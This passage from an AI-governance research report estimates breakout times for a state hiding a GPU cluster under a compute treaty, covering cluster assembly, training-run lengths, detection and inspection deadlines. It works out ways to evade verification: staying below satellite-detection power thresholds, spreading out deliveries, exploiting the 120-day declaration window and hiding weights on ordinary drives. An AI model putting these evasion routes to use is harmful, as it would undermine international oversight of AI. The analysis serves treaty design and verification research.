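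xAI's claim that it doubled the cluster in 92 days is harder to confirm. Its own timeline has 154 days between the first 100,000 chips and the full 200,000. If the 92 days ended in early February, they began in early November, but Nvidia was already describing the expansion as under way on October 28. The shorter figure probably covers only part of the work, such as installing the second batch of chips.

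Nvidia and xAI both compare these times with much longer ones. Advisers told xAI to expect 24 months, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of up to four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster*. Both companies benefit from making the project look extraordinary. Berg and Ho's comparison is more useful. They say that finishing a similar project in 16 months is usually considered very impressive.

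### Other builds, in Memphis, Texas and Inner Mongolia

xAI's second Memphis site also started with an existing building. According to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, the company bought a warehouse on March 7, 2025, and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by August 22. It rented gas turbines and ran them at a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it operate them for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and company statements to date the first cluster, of about 278,000 H100-equivalents, to October 19. That is seven and a half months after the purchase.

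SpaceX reports a much shorter time for this cluster, 91 days, and presents it as an improvement on the original 122. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20, and a post by Musk shows that some racks were already in the building in July. The 91 days therefore probably start with the first racks and leave out more than four months of work on the building. Measured from the start of each project, the second site took almost twice as long to reach its first cluster, although that cluster had nearly three times the computing capacity.

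SpaceX says it added a second cluster of the same size at Colossus 2 in 64 days. Epoch AI dates the two clusters about 24 weeks apart, and its images show builders adding cooling equipment for much of that time. The site then grew faster, with Epoch AI's estimate rising from 556,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents between April 6 and June 15, 2026. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1.475 million, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which put the site ahead of New Carlisle in power as well.

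Construction takes longer on empty land, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024 and full operation of the first building, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, to September 2025. The first racks arrived after 13 of those 16 months. Published figures for this build range from 12 to 16 months because some analysts start counting when the walls go up.

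After the first building opened, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to a report by The Information cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The third and fourth buildings fell behind schedule. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating in May 2026, but Cleanview found that they were not online in June. Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

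China's best-documented site, Huawei's Horinger campus, was even slower. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building, with just 19,000 H100-equivalents, was running in June 2025. The campus reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Huawei may have had to wait for its own Ascend chips, which are scarce, whereas a state with a hidden stock would already have its chips. These dates therefore don't prove that construction in China is slow.

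| Site | Started with | H100-equivalents | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Empty factory | 100,000 | 4 months |
| | | 200,000 | 9 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Empty warehouse | 278,000 | 7½ months |
| | | 556,000 | 13 months |
| | | 1.1 million | 15 months |
| Abilene, Texas | Empty land | 127,000 | 16 months |
| | | 509,000 | 24–27 months |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Empty land | 19,000 | 20 months |
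| | | 81,000 | 34 months |

Other sites built on empty land have similar timelines. Builders started clearing the ground for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no computing capacity there in July 2026. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI's range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale sites to go from construction to operation.

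### Why a hidden project could be slower or faster

These companies had help that a secret project would lack. Nvidia describes itself as a joint builder of Colossus. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock. xAI could rent generators from a company that owned 600 megawatts of turbines, and it could tell suppliers its plans without worrying about who else heard of them. The Memphis builds also attract attention because they were unusually fast, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical team would need.

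A covert builder would have to limit its staff, its deliveries and any work visible from outside. A limit on truck traffic alone can add weeks. If each truck carries ten racks, the 560 racks of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents fill 56 trucks, and at four trucks a day the deliveries take two weeks. The 2,800 racks of the largest cluster would take ten weeks. New cooling equipment is a greater problem because it usually stands outdoors. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers at Epoch AI count the fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power. The researchers concede that they may miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and 100 megawatts is enough for the 100,000 cluster in modern racks.

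On the other hand, commercial builders spend much of their time waiting for things that a violator could already have. They install chips as the factories ship them, and they negotiate with utilities and raise money as they go. In the United States, a large new grid connection can take four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*. A state could spend years preparing and could rehearse the installation on a declared cluster. Berg and Ho think that a government could build a cluster much faster than the most aggressive past projects, but they are less optimistic about how fast it could build power plants.

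Commercial builders also want their sites to run for many years, while a violator might need only a few months and could accept a cooling system that wears out early.

### How the tasks overlap

Much of the work on power, networking and testing can happen at the same time, so adding up the time each takes would give too high a total. The total equals the length of the critical path, project managers' term for the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before. A delay in any task on this path delays the whole project, while other tasks can run late without effect until they use up their spare time.

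For a cluster, two long tasks can run side by side. One crew prepares power and cooling, which takes a time P, while another obtains and lays the network, which takes a time N. The remaining work, R, consists of placing the racks and testing the cluster, less whatever the crews can do earlier. The total is roughly

T = max(P, N) + R.

Suppose a state has an empty building for 100,000 H100-equivalents in GB300 racks, and its network equipment is in storage. Power and cooling take 16 weeks, and cabling takes 3 weeks in parallel. The remaining work takes another 6 weeks, so the total is 22. If a larger crew finishes the cabling in one week, the total is still 22, because power and cooling still take 16. If the state cuts the wait for power to 8 weeks, the total falls to 14. If power is already connected, cabling becomes the longer task and the total is 9 weeks.

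Power and racks usually arrive in stages. This let xAI start training on day 81, with only about a third of its chips in place. A developer can therefore finish assembling a smaller cluster well before the full one.

### Estimates for the four sizes

These estimates cover the time from the decision to use the chips until most of the cluster trains steadily. They assume an experienced team, familiar hardware in good condition, about 100 technicians for the cabling, and a government that can have its own orders filled first. For bold entries, at least one end of the range comes from a real build. The rest are rough estimates based on the times for individual tasks.

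| H100-equivalents | Site and power ready, network in stock | Building ready, network missing | Building ready, power missing | Nothing ready, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–3 weeks | 2–5 weeks | 2–6 weeks | 6–10 months |
| 10,000 | 3–6 weeks | 1–3 months | 1½–4 months | **8–20 months** |
| 100,000 | **1½–4 months** | 2½–6 months | **4–8 months** | **15–34 months** |
| 500,000 | **3–9 months** | 5–12 months | **8–15 months** | **2–3½ years** |

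If the site and power are ready, testing takes most of the time for the two smaller clusters. Technicians can place six racks, or 125 H100 servers, in a few days, and the tests take another one to two weeks. A cluster of 10,000 needs up to two weeks of installation and two to four weeks of tests.

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the estimate combines one to four weeks of work in the hall, three to seven weeks of cabling and one to two months of testing, with some overlap. Real builds support this estimate, as xAI took about 60 days to install the first Colossus, and SpaceX reports 91 and 64 days for clusters with nearly three times the computing capacity.

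Other estimates of fit-out time are a little longer. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and the network. It judged that three months was enough to install 50,000 GB200 chips in the first building at Abilene, and it allows three months for servers at Horinger. These figures are partly Epoch AI's assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than a dated installation.

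For the largest cluster, the low end is based on Colossus 2, where Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity rose by 556,000 H100-equivalents in 70 days, plus a few weeks for testing. A state would need more than 100 technicians to match that pace. The high end assumes 500,000 individual H100s, which need so many links that 100 technicians would take about eight months to connect them.

**Network missing.** No publicly known build started with power and racks but no network, so the estimates in this column are the least certain. A government that requisitioned switches and optical parts from factories and existing data centers might collect them in one to three weeks for the smallest cluster and two to four months for the largest. An ordinary customer might wait more than a year for the same parts. Technicians could test individual servers before the parts arrive.

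If power isn't already available, a state might find 1.5 megawatts in days or weeks, but 15 megawatts could take one to three months. For 100,000 chips, the low estimate is the time the first Colossus took. The high estimate allows six months to get power and two months for testing.

For a cluster of 500,000 chips, the closest comparison is Colossus 2, which passed that size roughly a year after xAI bought the warehouse. A government might save a few months by seizing an existing power plant, but it could easily need 15 months in total if it had trouble finding enough generators.

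**If nothing is ready**, the main delay for a cluster of 1,000 is the half year or more that ordinary cooling equipment takes to arrive. The upper limit for 10,000 comes from the first building at Horinger, which took 20 months and held almost twice that capacity. Abilene and the whole Horinger campus set the ends of the range for 100,000, although Horinger had only 81,000 after 34 months.

The Abilene site passed 500,000 chips after 24 to 27 months. The upper limit on assembly time for a cluster of that size is the top of Epoch AI's range for gigawatt sites. SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data center, which is roughly in the middle of the range for 100,000 chips.

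The last column applies only to a state that insists on new construction. xAI also had no data center in Memphis when it started, but it found an empty factory and rented power. For a violator that could do the same, the second-to-last column applies instead, and assembly at the two larger sizes is shorter by about a year or more. Almost all countries have an empty industrial building large enough for 560 racks.

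Under the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions, inspectors would plan for the low end of the first column: two weeks for 1,000 H100-equivalents, three weeks for 10,000, six weeks for 100,000 and about three months for 500,000. A cluster 500 times as large takes only about six times as long to assemble, because a larger project can have more people working at once.

### The size at which each bottleneck takes over

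For a state with a building but no special preparation, labor and testing take the longest for clusters of up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Larger clusters need a third layer of network switches, and the network can then take the longest if the state has not stored any switches or optical parts.

Power and cooling become the main obstacle at 20 to 50 megawatts, which is about 13,000 to 33,000 H100s or 25,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents in modern racks. The network is therefore the main obstacle for only a narrow range of cluster sizes. If a state has stored its network equipment or can requisition it quickly, that range disappears, and the main obstacle shifts directly from testing to power as clusters get larger.

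If the state has power and cooling ready, testing is the longest task for clusters of up to roughly 100,000 H100s. At that size, 100 technicians would need 50 days for the cabling, about as long as an experienced team needs for the tests. With GB300 racks, which need fewer links, cabling doesn't overtake testing until around 300,000 H100-equivalents. These thresholds depend on crew size. With 300 technicians, cabling 500,000 H100-equivalents in GB300 racks would take a little over a month, and testing would remain the bottleneck at every size considered here.

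This makes workers more important to a well-prepared violator than to an unprepared one. A second crew can shorten the whole project at a site that has power and an unfinished network, but not at one that is still waiting for a transformer.

### What changes the total most

Site preparation has by far the largest effect on how long a big cluster takes to assemble. The following table starts with a state that has a suitable building, stored network equipment and an experienced team, but no power or cooling for 100,000 H100-equivalents. That state would need about six months to assemble the cluster, which is the middle of the range. Each row changes one condition, and all the results are estimates.

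| Change | New assembly time |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling ready in advance | 1½–4 months |
| Half as many technicians | Still about 6 months |
| New team with mixed or unfamiliar chips | 8–10 months |
| Network parts ordered as an ordinary customer | 13 months or more |
| No usable building, so the state builds a new site | 15–34 months |

Halving the number of technicians doesn't change the total assembly time, because cabling would then take 40 days for GB300 racks or 100 days for H100s and still finish before the power arrived. The type of chip matters mainly because modern racks might use little enough electricity to keep a site below the size where power becomes the bottleneck.

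For a cluster of 1,000 chips, the team's skill usually matters more than the power supply, because a new team working with a mixture of chips might need two to four extra weeks of testing. Site preparation would cause a longer delay than testing only if the state had to order new cooling equipment.

The team's skill also becomes the largest uncertainty for a big cluster once the site is ready. A new team would add two to four months for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly doubling the total assembly time from 1½–4 months to 3½–8. Inspectors can look for a building with more power and cooling than its owner needs, but would find it much harder to judge whether a secret team had practiced.

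## How much warning the training run adds

After assembling the cluster, the violator still has to train its model, and other states can still stop the project while it does. The length of the run follows from its size and the cluster's speed:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and 100,000 of them perform 3.4 × 10²⁴.

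| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 59 days |

The columns span the limits in published treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a set size: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The two with the 10²⁷ limit also cap cluster speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10²⁰ (about 100,000). A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 8 years on the largest cluster allowed under the lower cap and 293 days under the higher one.

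Forty percent utilization is optimistic for some teams. Olmo 3 32B is an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so its 5.5 trillion tokens required about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this training took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, which implies roughly 30 percent utilization. With all 1,024 chips from the start, it would have taken 40 days, whereas the rate in the table predicts 30.

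### Whether the warning comes from assembly or from training

The next table adds these run times to the assembly times for a state that already has its site, power and network equipment. It assumes that training starts only when the cluster is complete.

| H100-equivalents | Breakout for 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6–7 weeks | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
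| 10,000 | 3½–6½ weeks | 7–10 weeks | 10–11 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1½–4 months | 1½–4 months | 2½–5 months | 11–14 months |
| 500,000 | 3–9 months | 3–9 months | 3–9 months | 5–11 months |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all the warning time comes from assembly. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take at least six weeks to assemble and then break the cap after seven hours of training, so inspectors who waited for signs of training would be too late. But for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, training takes up about 90 percent of the breakout time.

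A larger cluster doesn't always finish a training run sooner. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 500,000 chips saves 23 days of training compared with one of 100,000, but takes at least six weeks longer to assemble. A state with 500,000 chips would therefore finish sooner if it started training once the first 100,000 were assembled.

A higher cap would give inspectors more time, since a violator would need a longer run to exceed it. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP adds more than nine months to the breakout time of a 10,000-chip cluster. But it would also let everyone legally train models with a hundred times more compute, possibly including some the treaty was meant to prevent.

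### Training while the cluster grows

A violator can shorten its breakout time by training on each batch of chips as soon as technicians have installed it. Suppose r chips come online every day and each performs c operations a day. After t days, the cluster has performed c × r × t²/2 operations. If r is 1,000, the cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 76 days, with 76,000 chips installed. If the violator waits for all 100,000 chips, installation takes 100 days and training another 29, for a total of 129 days.

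| Size of run | Training starts with the first chips | Training waits for all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days | 100 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 days | 103 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 76 days | 129 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 343 days | 393 days |

Overlapping training with installation saves 50 days if the run outlasts the installation, because the average chip starts 50 days sooner. The overlap matters far more for a short run. A violator could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with the first 8,000 chips, so under a low cap inspectors can't count on the time it takes to assemble the whole cluster.

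This idealized calculation assumes that every chip works on the day it arrives, that utilization stays at 40 percent as the cluster grows, and that nothing interrupts the run. The 76 days would become 90 if each batch first needed two weeks of tests, or 88 if utilization were 30 percent.

Developers can add chips during a run, as Olmo 3's did when they doubled their cluster after 9.5 days. Epoch AI also considers this possible with some engineering effort. However, a larger cluster works best when it processes more data in each training step, which can affect how well the model learns. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in which the developers increased the data per step to 134 million tokens partway through. They report no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that can force developers to go back to an earlier checkpoint.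 Neither example comes close to the hundredfold growth in the calculation, so a real violator would probably start with several thousand chips and add more in large groups.

### How long frontier runs last

According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee calculates that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size a month, or about one every 32 hours.

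Developers have mostly used faster clusters to train larger models, so their runs haven't become shorter. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. It found that the length of frontier runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Developers have an economic reason to eventually stop lengthening their training runs. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. The developer can buy chips now and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and train for less time. If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline gets total computation proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g, so the optimal run is shorter when computing power per dollar grows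 faster.

If only chips improve, at 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms raise g by 0.541, which cuts the best length to 1.2 years, and growing budgets cut it further to 6.5 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case in which developers also install new chips during the run, which makes the best length 10.2 months.

Epoch AI has also repeated the calculation with newer figures for chips and algorithms, leaving out budgets. This gives a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the growth in run length continues, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

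A violator with a fixed stock of hidden chips probably can't buy newer hardware, so its only reason to delay a run is to get better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, g is 1.1 and the best run length is about 11 months. If a treaty stops research everywhere, including in the hidden project, waiting brings no benefit, and a run of two or three years could make sense on a small cluster. The main drawback of a long run is then the risk that someone discovers it.

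### Experiments, failures and reinforcement learning

The run-time formula covers only the final run of a finished design. Developers first do many smaller runs to test ideas, and they often generate training data with other models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. It puts the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

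Spending is a reasonable guide to how long chips are busy, because developers pay for chips by the hour whether or not they use them efficiently. If a violator divided its chip time the same way, a 29-day final run would be part of 130 to 300 days of computing. However, a state could do many of the experiments before it started assembly.

The evidence that followers can skip experiments by copying others is weak. MiniMax has the highest share, as expected if it copies, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent too. Denain and Wu consider the comparison inconclusive.

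Failed runs also take time. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta's engineers trained the 2022 language model OPT on 128 servers, they could rarely go more than a day or two without a failure. Trinity Large's smooth run suggests that training has become more reliable, at least at 10²⁴ FLOP.

A company with enough chips can still release a model late. SpaceXAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but hadn't released it by December 7, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk said that month that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running the company's models. The report doesn't establish that the rewrite caused the delay. A chip shortage is an unlikely cause, though, because the company had agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

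After the main phase, called pretraining, developers improve a model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume utilization of at most about 20 percent. If a tenth of the operations in a 10²⁶-operation run were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, that tenth would take 12 days on 100,000 H100s and the rest would take 26, for a total of 38 days instead of 29.

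Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the final model. Pretraining and related stages took 47 days. Post-training took 9, partly because the developers repeated each stage with different settings. The last reinforcement learning runs took about 5 days, including at least one day lost to instability.

Evaluating the model need not add much warning time. A violator can test saved copies while training continues and skip the safety tests that a company would do before a public release. It would still want to know whether the model was good enough to justify the risk, and a disappointing result might lead to weeks of further training.

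### Starting from an existing model

The biggest shortcut is to skip pretraining by downloading the weights (the trained parameters) of an open model and training it further. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. Their draft treaty therefore sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate it.

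Training past that lower cap gives much less warning. A thousand H100s would exceed it in about 3 days at 40 percent utilization, or 12 days at the 10 percent assumed above for reinforcement learning. At the faster rate Scher and colleagues use, even the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites could exceed it in about 73 days, compared with two years for the main cap. So a violator that only wants to improve an existing model needs little time for either assembly or training.

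How much the violator gains depends on the model it starts with and how far post-training can improve it. In cybersecurity, the best open model is about six or seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A government with leading AI companies on its territory could start from one of their closed models instead.

Olmo 3 shows that a new version of a model can take little extra computing. After the first release, its developers continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1, which became their flagship model. This used about 8 percent as much chip time as the original 56 days of training. But a small model's improvement on reasoning tasks is weak evidence about whether the same method could turn a permitted frontier model into a dangerous one.

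### Better algorithms and faster arithmetic

Progress in algorithms would also shorten the run if the violator were aiming for a fixed level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every 8 months, another study finds a threefold drop each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses a fourfold drop each year. At these rates, a model that takes 293 days to train today would take between 73 and 104 days on the same cluster a year later.

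The time needed to reach 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP would stay the same.

Chips can also do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years to lower-precision formats. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization that the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days instead of 29.

The MIRI draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so training at lower precision would help a violator get past the cap sooner, not stay under it. The speedup isn't guaranteed, because less precise numbers can make training unstable. Only one of the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu studied used 8-bit training.

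### What other states can still prevent after training

The violator may have a useful model well before it finishes the forbidden one. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP passes 10²⁶ FLOP after a tenth of the time, or 29 days on 100,000 H100s. If other states stop the project on day 200, the violator can keep its last checkpoint and finish it with post-training elsewhere. An early checkpoint is usually weaker than a model designed for that amount of training, because developers often save their best data for the end, but a violator stopped late in a long run still has most of what it wanted.

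Once training ends, the violator can use the same chips to run the model. A trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 25 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 could hold 4,000 copies, and the smallest reference cluster could hold 40. Each copy can handle many requests at once.

Some uses need far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* notes that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, so even companies with huge data centers are short of chips for inference. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that newer hardware is much better suited to running agents than a stock of old H100s. If the violator wanted to automate a large part of its economy or run many thousands of AI researchers, other states could still limit the damage by disabling its cluster after the training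 run.

They could do much less if even a few copies of the model were dangerous, for example because they could design a weapon. The violator could copy the weights onto a handful of ordinary drives and hide them before anyone reached the cluster. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, less than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI draft allows in an undeclared set of chips, so a hidden model could run on hardware that inspectors had no reason to look for.

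This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop training before such a model exists. They argue that if one did exist, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive. The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the chips its owner had lost.

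## Time needed to detect a hidden cluster and stop it

A long breakout time helps other states only if they notice the project, establish what it is, and shut it down before the violator finishes its model. Researchers have written much more about finding hidden clusters than about stopping them. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, doesn't cover what happens after someone discovers a violation.

### From a first sign to evidence

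Detection usually begins with something that doesn't fit, such as a row of rented generators beside a building that should need little power. Analysts start to suspect a hidden cluster when they connect this sign with other information, perhaps a delivery of coolant pumps or a group of engineers leaving their jobs without explanation. Governments considering sanctions or an attack will want more evidence, such as an inspector's count of the racks or documents from someone inside the project.

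The agreement's rules affect how long it takes to get such evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a verified photograph of one undeclared GB300 rack could be enough, whatever its chips were doing. If a treaty allowed large private clusters and limited only training, other states would have to show what the chips had been computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, mentions a shortcut from nuclear nonproliferation. If a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, other states can presume it has something to hide, and the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then need only enough evidence to justify a visit.

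Even so, a suspicion can go unresolved for a long time. The known smuggling cases took between two months and two and a half years to become public, and intelligence agencies often can't share their best evidence without exposing its source.

### Which clusters inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues think states could locate large data centers within days or weeks. Their plan sets a target date for registering clusters of each size, counted from when the agreement takes effect. They also rate the methods available to foreign inspectors.

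| H100-equivalents | Target date | Methods rated very useful for international verification |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Satellites and aircraft, electricity data, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, monitoring of the black market |
| 100 | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
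| 16 | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, monitoring of the black market |

These dates depend on most owners reporting their chips and the domestic authorities helping with the search. Scher and colleagues give no date for finding a cluster that a government is hiding. They expect the search for secret state projects to continue for years through satellite monitoring, inspections and interviews.

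*How to Catch a GPU* also finds that clusters are much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. In the test the paper relies on, a program that searches satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

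According to the paper, this is a single analysis and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also depends on the hardware. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, 10 megawatts would run nearly 13,000 of them.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the larger size difficult to conceal. It sets a rough upper limit by counting chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced. One MIRI researcher has guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's own draft.

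### Combining several methods

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use equipment attached to the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

Network taps can't monitor chips that inspectors have never seen, so the search for a hidden cluster depends mainly on people. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but they are unsure how well these methods work. That depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Their plan uses satellite images only as a supplement, because they consider this evidence less robust.

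A report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by Harack and colleagues, uses a similar mixture. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, both this report and the RAND paper include satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and human intelligence. The Oxford report adds monitoring of electricity consumption, and the RAND paper adds cyber and signals intelligence.

Suppose three independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of finding a site within three months. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or 22 percent. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, because a site inside a military base, for example, could be closed to aircraft, inspectors and neighbors.

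The number of people who know about a project matters as much for detection as its electricity use. Suppose each of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of informing another government in any given month. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report within a month is about 10 percent. With 300 people over six months, it is 83 percent, though that falls to 16 percent if the individual chance is only 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the real rate, but a project is more exposed the more workers it needs and the longer it needs them.

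Over a much longer period, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its Plan A scenario less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and advancing fast enough to succeed. A member of the team also estimated a chance of around 10 percent that such a project would secretly build AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040, and a chance of about 50 percent that the agreement itself would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. The team expects lie detectors and better monitoring technology to make it very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

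These odds are a poor guide to a breakout that takes only a few months. If inspectors had a constant 19 percent chance of finding a project each year, the project would have a 10 percent chance of staying hidden for the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it in its first six months.

### Deadlines in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty sets several deadlines that could limit how long a violation goes unnoticed. The last column compares them with the assembly times estimated earlier.

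| Requirement | Time allowed | Short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Move all clusters above the limit into declared sites | 120 days | No for 10,000 H100-equivalents at a ready site (3–6 weeks), and usually not for 100,000 (1½–4 months) |
| Update the register of declared clusters | Every 90 days | Not for 10,000 at a ready site, but yes for 100,000 if power is missing (4–8 months) |
| Give notice before moving declared chips | 14 days | Yes, though barely for 1,000 at a ready site (2–3 weeks) |
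| Reach a declared site from an international airport | 12 hours | Yes |
| Answer another state's concern | 5 days | Yes |
| Open a suspected site after the council calls for an inspection | 24 hours | Yes |

The 120-day deadline leaves the largest gap. A state could assemble 10,000 chips at a ready site and train past the 10²⁴ FLOP cap before it had to finish declaring its stock. Trucks carrying chips would also be common during those months, which would help a violator hide its own shipments. To close part of the gap, Scher and colleagues propose sending personnel to major data centers on day 1 to stop owners from removing chips.

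The register and the 14-day notice cover only declared chips, so they would expose a state that took chips out of a monitored site but not one that kept undeclared chips in a secret warehouse. The rule on transfers still helps, because inspectors who found an unannounced convoy of racks would have evidence of a violation before anyone plugged the racks in.

An inspection of a suspected site could work quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents fills 56 trucks, so a violator couldn't empty the site within 24 hours, especially since officials from another state could search every vehicle that left. Six racks, enough for 1,000 H100-equivalents, would fit on one truck, but officials could search that truck too.

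Getting permission for the inspection could be much harder. An inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. If inspectors had no good leads and had to choose at random among 1,000 plausible sites, they would have a 2 percent chance of visiting the right one in a year.

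The United States and China would also each run their own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical body collects. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without relying on another country's cooperation. A state with its own evidence could respond without waiting for an inspection, though it might have trouble convincing its allies.

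### How long each response takes

Under the draft, states would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before turning to sabotage or force, but they could skip these steps in an emergency. The durations below are rough estimates.

| Response | Time to start | Time until it might stop a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 day to 2 weeks with the council's approval | Only if the violator gives in once exposed |
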